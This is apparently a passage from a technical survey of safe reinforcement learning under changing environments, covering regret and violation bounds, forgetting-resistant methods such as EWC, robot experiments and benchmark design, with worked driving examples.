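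The experiment also lets the detector read the current context directly from the simulator, so there is almost no detection delay. A real car would have to infer other drivers' aggressiveness from their behaviour, which is the hardest part of the problem. Until it had done so, LILAC+ would set its constraints for the old traffic.

### Adjustment speed as a constraint

The survey noted that no known method explicitly treated the speed of adjustment as a safety constraint. In July, Tomashevskiy proposed one that does. A neural network summarises recent transitions as a context estimate $\hat\kappa_t$, and another predicts the context $\Delta=10$ updates ahead. The *adaptation demand* is the distance between the two:

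$$A_t=\lVert\hat\kappa_{t+\Delta}-\hat\kappa_t\rVert,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{A_t}{C}$$

The *recovery capacity* $C$ comes from training. The designer collects the changes after which the agent's average violation rate over the next 1,000 steps stayed below a chosen level, and sets $C$ to a high quantile of their sizes. If $\rho_t$ exceeds 1, the agent lowers the highest predicted risk it accepts from $\tau_0$ to

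$$\tau_t=\tau_0-\lambda(\rho_t-1)$$

Suppose $A_t=0.6$, $C=0.4$, $\tau_0=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The ratio is 1.5 and the accepted risk falls to 0.15, so the safety filter now rejects an action with a predicted risk of 0.17. The method can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward during learning.

This definition of capacity has a weakness because it counts only successful recoveries. If the agent faced 100 changes of size 0.4 and recovered from ten of them, those ten could set $C$ at 0.4. The method would then treat the next change of that size as manageable, although the agent had failed to recover from 90 of the 100.

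Tomashevskiy tested the method on the merging car with ten training runs per variant:

| Share of steps with a violation | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Safety filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

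The full method had the fewest violations in the first 1,000 steps, but its confidence interval overlaps that of the filter alone, and the filter alone did better on the other two measures. The results also provide little evidence about recovery from a single change. The traffic switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contains about 500 further switches. This frequent switching probably explains why the unprotected agent did equally badly in the early and late windows.

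The table also conflicts with the paper's definitions. In the two middle rows, the worst window has a lower violation rate than the average of windows of the same length, which cannot happen under those definitions. At least one column must follow a different calculation from the one described, so the exact figures are unreliable. The paper reports neither the forecast errors nor a full analysis of reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from forecasting and how much from general caution.

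### A jump without precedent

Forecasts rely on patterns in past data. If a car has driven only on dry roads and suddenly meets ice, a predictor that counts past transitions will forecast another dry road. The adaptation demand is then close to zero, so the agent does not tighten its constraints. Chandak and colleagues state that their method does not ensure safety when performance jumps, and Tomashevskiy describes a similar limitation of LILAC+ when abrupt changes fall outside what its predictor covers.

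A defender of forecasting could reply that the agent can also base its caution on how wrong its recent forecasts have been. For example, the car could subtract its largest recent forecast error from the friction it predicts. If it predicts 0.8 and its largest recent error is 0.05, it plans for 0.75 and drives at up to 24.3 m/s. After an error of 0.5, it plans for 0.3 and slows to 15.3 m/s.

This reply works for the second patch of ice but not the first, because the allowance, like a conformal error bound, grows only after an informative reading on the ice. The detection delay therefore returns. To keep the car safe on the first patch, the designer has to choose a minimum allowance that doesn't depend on the car's record.

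The designer also has to decide how long a large error should affect the allowance. If the car keeps the allowance of 0.5 forever, one icy morning will limit it to 15.3 m/s on every dry road afterwards. If it drops the allowance after a week without large errors, it will again be driving at 24.3 m/s when it reaches the first ice of the next winter.

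## What can be proved when the environment keeps changing

A minimum allowance for forecast errors may protect the car on its first patch of ice, but the designer can't use it to estimate the total harm over a whole winter of freezing and thawing. Learning theorists try to put an upper bound on that total. They let the environment change over $K$ episodes and compare the agent with a policy chosen by someone who knew every change in advance.

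### Adding up losses and violations

*Dynamic regret* is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy for each episode:

$$\text{DR}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_r^k(\pi_k^*)-J_r^k(\pi_k)\Big]$$

Here $J_r^k$ is the expected reward in episode $k$, $\pi_k$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy that meets the cost limit $d$ in that episode. *Static* regret instead compares the agent with one policy used in all episodes.

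There are two ways to add up violations:

$$V(K)=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c^k(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\qquad V_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_c^k(\pi_k)-d\Big]_+$$

The symbol $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in $V$ but not in $V_+$. In the earlier example, 50 episodes have a cost of 300 each, 950 have a cost of 5 each, and the limit is 25. If these are expected costs, $V$ is zero and $V_+$ is 13,750.

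The *variation budget* $B$ limits how much the environment changes in total. It is the sum of a budget for rewards, one for costs and one for dynamics. With $H$ steps per episode, the budget for dynamics is

$$B_P=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\big\lVert P_{k+1,h}(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_{k,h}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states. If an action that always led to a safe stop now always leads to a collision, the sum is 2. With ten steps per trip, each freeze or thaw can therefore add 20 to the budget.

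Because each step has its own dynamics, this definition can include a road that freezes halfway through a trip. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is more restrictive and assumes that the dynamics change only between episodes.

### How often to start again

To avoid relying on outdated data, an agent can *restart*, which means discarding its data after every $W$ episodes and learning again.

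A rough calculation gives the best interval. After $n$ episodes of learning, the estimation error is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss over one interval is of order $\sqrt W$. There are $K/W$ intervals, which makes the total $K/\sqrt W$. The data also become outdated. If the environment changes by $b$ within an interval, old data can mislead the agent by about $b$ in each of the $W$ episodes. Over all intervals, this adds at most $WB$. The agent therefore has to minimise

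$$\frac{K}{\sqrt W}+WB$$

With 10,000 episodes and a variation budget of 10, the two losses are:

| Restart every | Loss from relearning | Loss from outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 episodes | 3,162 | 100 | 3,262 |
| 63 episodes | 1,260 | 630 | 1,890 |
| 1,000 episodes | 316 | 10,000 | 10,316 |

The best interval is $(K/2B)^{2/3}$, which gives a total loss of about $1.9\,K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$. The same trade-off made seven readings the best window for estimating friction.

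Discounting old data involves the same trade-off. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) points out that methods with a fixed window or discount rate can do badly when change is irregular or its rate is unknown.

### Three guarantees

In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2022) allow rewards, costs and dynamics to change. Their agent must know upper bounds on the variation budget and on how much the best policy changes. It also needs one of two further pieces of information, one of which is a margin $\gamma$ by which some policy stays below the limit in every episode. With finitely many states, regret and violation then both grow as $K^{2/3}$, and the restart interval for the data depends on $K$ and $B$ in the same way as in the rough calculation.

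Alternatively, a designer who knows how much the costs and dynamics will vary between restarts can get regret of order $K^{2/3}$ with violation of order $K^{5/6}$, or $K^{3/4}$ for both. Ding and Lavaei suggest this for energy systems, where forecasts of demand are usually available. They also let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, which makes sense if a surplus of electricity can make up for an earlier shortage, but not in driving, where a trip without a collision doesn't make up for a crash.

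*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to know the variation budget $B$. An outer algorithm tries several guesses for $B$, each for a block of episodes, and learns to favour those that gave high rewards within the limit. It tries them in the real environment, so a bad guess can cause real violations.

In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) do not let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. They measure change by the *corruption* $C$, the total distance between the actual average rewards or costs and the closest fixed values. The agent doesn't need to know $C$, but the dynamics must stay the same.

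| | What may change | What the result requires | Regret | Violation | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, finitely many states | Rewards, costs, dynamics | Known budgets and a known margin | $K^{2/3}$ | $K^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, finitely many states | Rewards, costs, dynamics | A margin in every episode; the budget may be unknown | $K^{4/5}$, or $K^{8/9}$ if the budget is unknown | Zero for large enough $K$ | Yes |
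| Stradi and colleagues | Rewards, costs | Fixed dynamics | $\sqrt K+C$ | $\sqrt K+C$ | No |

The regrets are not directly comparable, because the first two are dynamic and the third is static.

$B$ and $C$ also measure the same events differently. Suppose an action's cost rises from 0 to 1 halfway through 1,000 single-step episodes and stays there. The variation budget is 1, but the corruption is 500, because the errors of any fixed value add up to at least 500. If the cost is 1 in only ten isolated episodes, the variation budget is 20 and the corruption is 10. A bound based on $C$ therefore suits brief disruptions better than a lasting change such as winter. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that arbitrary changes in reward make such a bound useless even if the constraints stay fixed, although regret and violation of order $\sqrt K$ are possible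 in that case.

Unlike DOPE, all three algorithms are optimistic about safety, so they may try unsafe actions after a restart. Ding and Lavaei's algorithm also periodically resets the policy to choose every action with equal probability. If the car could drive only at 15 or 25 m/s, it would choose 25 m/s on half its trips after a reset. On the slippery road, this has an expected cost of 0.01 per trip, ten times the limit.

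### What a rate of $K^{7/8}$ means

Wei and colleagues also study a linear setting, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of $d_\phi$ known features. With an unknown budget, their violation bound is of order $K^{7/8}$. The average per episode is of order

$$\frac{K^{7/8}}{K}=K^{-1/8}$$

After 100 million episodes, this average is 0.1, ignoring constant factors. If each trip is an episode, a car that makes ten trips a day would need about 27,000 years to complete that many. Halving the average takes 256 times as many episodes.

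The omitted factors make the bound much weaker. One of them, $d_\phi^{5/4}H^{9/4}$, is about 3,200 for ten features and ten steps per episode. With this factor included, the bound on the average violation is about 320, although the total cost over ten steps is at most 10. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would stay above 10 until the agent had completed about $10^{20}$ episodes.

A different method, based on convex optimisation, improves the rate to $K^{3/4}$ for both regret and violation. Ignoring constant factors, the average per episode is then 0.01 after 100 million episodes.

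Wei and colleagues can also achieve zero cumulative violation by making the agent aim slightly below the limit. The savings eventually outweigh the earlier violations, so this result depends on cancellation. For the $K^{7/8}$ method, the condition has the form

$$K^{1/8}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{constant}}{\delta}\,d_\phi^{5/4}B^{1/4}H^{9/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the safety margin. The paper prints $K^8$ on the left, but its own choice of tightening implies $K^{1/8}$. The difference is enormous. If the right-hand side is 10, two episodes satisfy the printed condition, while the corrected one requires 100 million.

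The condition for finitely many states is also very demanding. For two states, two actions, two steps, a margin of 1 and a variation budget of 1, the published formula requires more than $10^{42}$ episodes. The formula's constants are probably very conservative. In a grid-world simulation, the algorithm quickly learned a good policy that met the constraint while the environment changed.

### When constraints change arbitrarily

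Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that some goals are unattainable however long the agent learns. Their example is a simple game, which we can picture as a choice of speed. In each round, the car drives fast or slowly while an opponent makes the road good or bad:

| | Good road | Bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
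| Slow | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The average penalty must not stay above zero in the long run. If at most half the rounds have a bad road, the car could meet this limit by always driving fast and would earn 1 per round. The number of bad rounds is not known in advance.

The opponent keeps the road bad as long as the car has driven fast in more than three quarters of all rounds so far. Once this share falls to three quarters, the opponent makes the road good for as many rounds as the bad stretch lasted, then starts again.

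Suppose the car drives fast for 600 bad rounds, then slowly for 200 to bring its penalty down. The road is then good for 800 rounds, and the car drives fast in all of them. It earns $600-200+800=1{,}200$. Driving fast in all 1,600 of these rounds would have earned 1,600, and the penalties would have cancelled exactly. But if the car had actually kept driving fast, the road would have stayed bad and the car's average penalty would have remained above 0.5.

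Whenever a good stretch ends, the car has driven fast in at most 7/8 of the rounds, so its average regret is at least 1/8. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its average regret and average violation both shrink to zero. Here the car can see everything that has happened but doesn't know what the opponent will do next, whereas in the two-environment argument it lacked evidence about the present road.

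A weaker guarantee is still possible. If the road is bad in half the rounds, Mannor and colleagues' results guarantee the car an average reward of 0.5 within the penalty limit, which is the highest guarantee possible in the game.

### How later results avoid the impossibility

Many later results compare the agent with a less ambitious benchmark. In the driving game with half the rounds bad, the benchmarks earn:

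| Benchmark | Average reward |
|---|---|
| One policy that meets the limit on average over all rounds | 1 |
| The best policy for each round, which meets the limit in that round | 0.5 |
| One policy that meets the limit in every round | 0.25 |

Ding and Lavaei use a benchmark that may change but must meet the limit in every episode, as do Wei and colleagues. Both papers also assume that total variation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the agent has time to adjust. The 2024 paper by Stradi and colleagues keeps the most ambitious benchmark and adds $C$ to the bound. In the game, $C$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound allows a loss in every round, which is consistent with the impossibility result.

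Other results relax different parts of the problem. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the benchmark to keep to its budget over shorter periods. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) allows constraints to change arbitrarily and still proves that average violation tends to zero, but it guarantees the agent only a fraction of the best possible reward.

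### The best bounds now known

In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) prove the strongest recent rate, which is $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes for both regret and violation. Safe episodes don't cancel unsafe ones in the violation total. The result allows rewards and costs to change arbitrarily and doesn't require a safety margin. With ten features and ten steps per episode, the bound on average violation after 100 million episodes is about 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

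The result depends on other strong assumptions. The dynamics must stay the same, and after each episode the agent learns the reward and cost of every action in every state, including actions it didn't take. If each trip were a single choice of speed, the car would learn after a slow trip how dangerous a fast one would have been. That feedback would remove much of the conflict between exploration and safety.

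The benchmark is also a single policy that meets the limit in every episode. If the road is sometimes slippery, this policy has to drive carefully enough for a slippery road even when the road is dry. Low regret may therefore mean only that the agent does as well as a robust policy.

Si Salem studies regret against a changing benchmark in *bandits*, problems with actions but no states. If the agent knows how much the rewards vary, its regret is of order $K^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ or better, where $V$ measures this variation. The violation with cancellation is of order $\sqrt K$, whether or not the agent knows $V$. These results require that some fixed mixture of actions stays strictly within the limit in every round.

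Si Salem also cites a matching lower bound:

$$\text{DR}(K)\ \ge\ \text{constant}\times\min\big(K^{2/3}V^{1/3},\ \sqrt{KP}\big)$$

where $P$ is the total movement of the best mixture of actions. A bandit is a decision problem with one state, so this bound also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. The $K^{2/3}$ in Ding and Lavaei's regret bound is thus the best possible in general. The lower bound concerns reward and doesn't prove that an agent must violate its constraints.

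When the dynamics change, Ding and Lavaei's bound on violation is also of order $K^{2/3}$. Wei and colleagues can reduce cumulative violation to zero, but only for very large $K$ and with a higher regret bound. That bound is of order $K^{4/5}$ when there are finitely many states and the budget is known. While the dynamics change, none of these results bounds violations without letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, and a car on a freezing road would need such a guarantee.

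### The first episode after a change

Suppose an agent goes through $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ episodes, and the environment changes 100 times. After each change, the agent exceeds its cost limit by 1 in each of the next ten episodes. Its total violation is 1,000, which equals $\sqrt K$, even if episodes below the limit don't offset those above it. An agent could therefore exceed its limit after every change and still match the rate of Yu and colleagues.

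If an agent needs a fixed number of episodes to recover from each change, and the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, then its total violation also grows more slowly than $K$. Its average violation per episode tends to zero because changes become rarer, even though the harm after each change stays the same. A designer who cares about that harm needs a separate bound on the violation in the episodes that follow a change.

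To limit individual actions as well, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining cost budget into a limit for each step, as LILAC+ does.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) aims to keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode, including the first, with high probability. Rewards may change arbitrarily, but costs must come from a fixed distribution, and the agent must already know a policy that stays strictly below the limit. To have the same protection after a change, the agent would need to already know a safe policy for the new conditions before it had any data from them.

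## Keeping safe behaviour through repeated changes

When conditions change to ones an agent has met before, it may already have a safe policy for them. A car that learned to drive slowly on ice last winter should not have to learn it again this winter. But an agent that keeps training a single neural network often loses such knowledge, because each update changes parameters that also determine the network's behaviour in other conditions. Researchers call this loss *catastrophic forgetting*.

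### How a car forgets about ice

Suppose the car sets its speed in m/s by the formula $v=a+bs$, where $s$ is 1 on cold days and 0 on warm ones. The best speed is 15 m/s on cold days, when the road is slippery, and 25 m/s on warm days, when it is dry. After the first summer of training, $a=25$ and $b=0$. In winter both parameters affect the speed equally, so training lowers them by the same amount, to $a=20$ and $b=-5$, and the car drives at 15 m/s. In the second summer, training raises $a$ back to 25, but $b$ stays at $-5$ because it has no effect on warm days. On the first cold day of the second winter, the car therefore drives at 20 m/s and needs 68 m to stop.

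Every trip in the second summer was safe, so a designer who watched only the current cost would have seen no problem. Each winter of relearning halves the error. The car starts the third winter at 17.5 m/s, and the sixth winter is the first it starts at a safe speed. The values $a=25$ and $b=-10$ would suit both seasons, but ordinary training doesn't favour them.

### Adding the past to the constraints

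Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define a problem that rules out this kind of forgetting. They divide time into *tasks*, each with its own dynamics, rewards and cost limits. During task $\tau$, the agent should solve (in slightly different notation)

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r^{\tau}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{cases}J_r^{\kappa}(\pi)\ge J_r^{\kappa}(\pi_\kappa^*)-\varepsilon & \text{for every earlier task }\kappa\\[2pt] J_c^{\kappa}(\pi)\le d^{\kappa} & \text{for every earlier task }\kappa\text{ and for }\tau\end{cases}$$

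Here $\pi_\kappa^*$ is the best policy the agent found in task $\kappa$, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of reward the designer will tolerate. The second line applies to earlier tasks as well as the current one, so a car driving in July must still have a policy that is safe on ice.

One policy can meet all these conditions only if the agent can tell the tasks apart. If the car had no temperature reading, any speed low enough for ice would lose a lot of reward on dry roads, so the problem would have no solution for a small $\varepsilon$.

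### Elastic weight consolidation

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to parameters that mattered in earlier tasks. When the agent has finished task $A$ and trains on task $B$, it minimises

$$L_B+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{A}\big)^2$$

$L_B$ is the ordinary training loss for the new task, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i^{A}$ is its value at the end of task $A$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is an estimate of the *Fisher information*:

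$$F_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta^{A}}(a_n\mid s_n)\right)^2$$

The sum runs over $N$ recorded states and actions from task $A$. A parameter has high importance if a small change in it would noticeably alter the probabilities of those actions.

In the car example, $b$ has no influence in the first summer, so its importance is zero and only $a$ is protected. Winter training can then leave $a$ at 25 and lower $b$ to −10, which is the solution for both seasons.

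This works less well if the designer adds the penalty only after the first winter, when $a=20$, $b=-5$ and both parameters are equally important. If the penalty on $a$ has the same weight as the summer task, $a$ settles at 22.5, so the car drives too slowly in summer and starts the next winter at 17.5 m/s. To start that winter at a safe speed, the penalty would have to be about 16 times as heavy as the summer task, but it would then hold the summer speed at 20.3 m/s. This is called a trade-off between *stability*, the ability to keep old knowledge, and *plasticity*, the ability to learn something new. EWC also treats each parameter separately, so it penalises raising $a$ and lowering $b$ together, even though the two changes would cancel out in winter.

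### Two ways to add safety

Ordinary EWC preserves the agent's earlier behaviour whether or not it was safe, so Coursey and colleagues propose two variants. Both build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

*Safe EWC* subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\,C(s,a)$$

with $\beta=5$. This is a fixed price on harm, with no limit that the agent has to meet.

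*Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) changes the importance assigned to each parameter and leaves the reward unchanged. It multiplies each term in the Fisher sum by $1/(1+c_n)$, where $c_n$ is the cost of that step. Parameters that produced unsafe actions lose some protection, so later training can change them more easily. But CF-EWC does not discourage unsafe actions in the present task. If each step's cost is either 0 or 1, an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one.

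### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

The researchers tested these variants on three simulated benchmarks:

- In *Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity*, a two-legged running robot loses its front or back leg and later gets it back. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.21 m/s.
- In *Damaged Ant Velocity*, a four-legged robot loses both front or both back legs, and the limit is 2.62 m/s.
- In *Safe Continual World*, a robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug on its side.

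The running robots go through eight periods of a million steps each, and the arm has two million steps per task. The speed rule for the running robots and the mug rule for the arm stay the same throughout.

The comparison covered eight algorithms with five random seeds each. Plain PPO was the baseline. Three algorithms had safety constraints but no protection against forgetting: CPO, PPO-Lag (PPO with a Lagrangian penalty for unsafe behaviour) and CPPO-PID, which also adjusts that penalty according to how constraint violations have changed over time. PPO+EWC and experience replay, which mixes old data into each update, had protection against forgetting but no safety constraints. The other two were Safe EWC and CF-EWC. Experience replay ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.

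*Normalised forgetting* measures how much reward the agent has lost when it returns to a task, as a share of what it had gained by learning it. If training raised the reward from 0 to 2,000 and the agent starts its next visit at 1,000, the value is 0.5. On HalfCheetah, the averages over tasks and seeds were:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost (± standard deviation) |
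|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

Safe EWC had the lowest total cost and forgot much less than CPO, but its cost varied so much that the difference in cost between the two is uncertain. With the intact robot, Safe EWC's cost was about half of CPO's (433 against 832). With the front leg missing, its cost was about nine times CPO's (359 against 39), with a standard deviation of 613.

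Another reason the total cost favours Safe EWC is that Safe EWC was penalised for every unit of cost, whereas the three constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 25 and gained nothing by going below it. A higher total for CPO therefore doesn't mean that CPO broke its limit more often.

It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding it to PPO left normalised forgetting at 0.242, which fell to 0.180 only when the penalty on the reward was added too. The researchers did not test PPO with the reward penalty alone, so the penalty might account for most of the effect.

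Coursey and colleagues also tried moving the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss. The results matched those of PPO+EWC to every reported digit. They suggest that the cost term was too weak. A simpler explanation is that a measured cost is a constant in the loss, so it increases the loss without changing its gradient.

On the ant, Safe EWC had almost the same reward as CPPO-PID, but its total cost was 312 ± 66, compared with 801 ± 83 for CPPO-PID. Most algorithms were still improving when the sequence ended, so they had little to forget, and many performed better at the start of a repeated task than they had at the end of their previous training on it.

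### When safety means doing nothing

The arm tasks were harder for Safe EWC, which completed them only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO and 89% for PPO. It pushed the button in 39% of attempts, closed the tap in 3% and never closed the drawer. Its normalised forgetting was low, at 0.070, but it had hardly learned the tasks, so it had little to forget. CPPO-PID had the lowest total cost but succeeded only 1% of the time.

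The size of the penalties probably contributed to these failures. A running robot at the speed limit receives a reward of about 3.2 per step, so with $\beta=5$, speeding increases its reward only above roughly 8.2 m/s. With Safe EWC, a fallen mug incurs a penalty of 450 at every step until the arm sets it upright. The cost limit may have caused a similar problem for the constrained algorithms. The researchers kept it at 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. If the limit applies to the total cost of a 500-step episode, as is usual in such benchmarks, it allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees.

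The running robots have the opposite weakness as a test of safety, because a robot that forgets how to run is slow and therefore safe, so its cost may fall. Experience replay kept its cost low largely because its robots forgot how to run.

### CPO's costs at a task change

CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. The cost rose again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes.

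The second rise is better evidence for this than the first. Before its first visit, CPO had never moved the arm towards the button, so it may have lacked experience of that path. By the second visit, it had already learned to push the button but had to relearn how to do so without hitting the mug.

Safe EWC showed no such rise at these changes. Over the whole button task, though, its total cost averaged 42,172, compared with 8,388 for CPO, which also succeeded every time. Both figures vary widely between seeds. A designer who cares most about the first minutes after a change might prefer Safe EWC, while one who cares about total harm might prefer CPO. The benchmark's measure of forgetting would not help either of them choose, because it covers reward or success and leaves out cost.

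The same formula could measure how much safe behaviour an agent forgets. The measure would be the average cost in the first 20 episodes of a return visit minus the average cost in the last 20 episodes of the previous visit. It would have to appear beside the success rate, because an arm that never moves would show no forgetting.

The experiments also make favourable assumptions. The constraints are soft, and the agent knows when each task begins, whereas a car would need time to detect the change. The study tests only *on-policy* algorithms, which learn mainly from data collected by the current policy, and leaves out methods that add new parts to the network for new tasks. Because there are only three conditions and the agent knows when they change, a designer could save a separate policy for each one, as long as the agent could recognise which condition had returned.

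### Adapting a real robot arm

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use EWC to protect one general policy instead of a series of earlier tasks. Their method, SCDA, has two stages:

1. The agent trains in simulation with widely randomised physical parameters and a limit on cost. It then calculates how important each network parameter is to the resulting policy.
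2. The agent continues to learn on the real robot, still with a limit on cost, while EWC holds the important parameters close to their values from simulation.

The first experiment used two joints of a KUKA industrial arm, which had to reach four targets and hold its position. An episode ended with a cost if a joint reached a preset angle. On the real robot, the agent practised each target for 100 episodes of up to ten seconds, with a cost limit one tenth of that used in simulation.

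Agents that optimised only the reward learned to move faster, overshot the target, triggered the safety stop and didn't recover. Agents that also limited cost became safer, but without EWC they specialised in the current target and did worse on the others. SCDA was the only variant to improve the combined score over all four targets. However, it was slower to become safe where the policy from simulation was poor, because the EWC penalty restricted useful changes as well as harmful ones.

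In the second experiment, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box without hitting the stand beneath it. After 100 practice episodes with the box in one position, the success rate on the real robot rose from 20% to 60% over five seeds, and the trained policy had no collisions in the final test. All the success rates are multiples of 20%, so each seed may have been tested with only one grasp, which would mean successes rose from one to three out of five. If practice had no effect, an increase at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. The final test also does not count any collisions during practice, which matter most for safe adaptation.

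In these experiments, the robot moved from simulation to reality and switched from one target to the next, but the robot itself did not change. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change stays within the range of conditions covered in simulation, and their method can't yet detect a change outside that range. For the car, a policy trained on friction between 0.3 and 0.8 would contain nothing useful for snow that EWC could preserve.

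### What common benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons of safe reinforcement learning methods use benchmarks in which the environment stays the same. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. Some obstacles move, but the main experiments keep the robots' dynamics fixed. They measure the reward and safety cost of trained policies, usually with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

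*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a designer can change quantities such as gravity, mass or the slipperiness of a surface, at any step or between episodes, and decide whether the agent is told. But it scores agents by reward or regret and has no separate safety cost. In its Bridge task, reaching a goal earns 1 and falling into a hole loses 1, so an agent that does each half the time averages zero, the same as one that never moves.

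An older suite, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), lets researchers both set constraints and inject repeatable disturbances into a robot's commands, measurements and inertial properties, such as its mass.

| Benchmark | Can the dynamics change during a run? | Is there a separate safety measure? | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Not in the main experiments | Yes | Reward and cost |
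| NS-Gym | Yes | No | Reward, regret |
| safe-control-gym | Yes, through disturbances | Yes | Control performance, data efficiency, safety |
| Damaged HalfCheetah and Ant | Yes, every million steps | Yes | Final reward, forgotten reward, total cost |
| Safe Continual World | The task changes every two million steps | Yes | Success, forgotten success, total cost |

None of these scores isolates the cost just after a change, although Coursey and colleagues plot it for two algorithms. A total over a million steps or an average over many episodes can hide a dangerous start. Run and Ding recommend reporting recovery after each shift, and varying how often shifts occur and how easily the agent can observe them. They add that research on in-context adaptation has no shared reporting standard. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), also names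 benchmarking and preserving safety across updates as research priorities.

Results from different studies are hard to compare, even when the environment does not change. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same task, in which a car-like robot presses buttons, and measured safety costs of 1.75, 3.30 and 3.65 times the limit. The choice of implementation therefore made more difference than many papers claim for a new algorithm.

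An agent's performance in a changing environment can depend on whether it is told about the changes. In a pole-balancing task from Keplinger and colleagues where the pole grew steadily heavier, one planning algorithm averaged a reward of 109 without notice of the changes and 1,392 with it. In the Bridge task, another algorithm did better without notice. A comparison between two algorithms therefore means little unless both receive the same information about each change.
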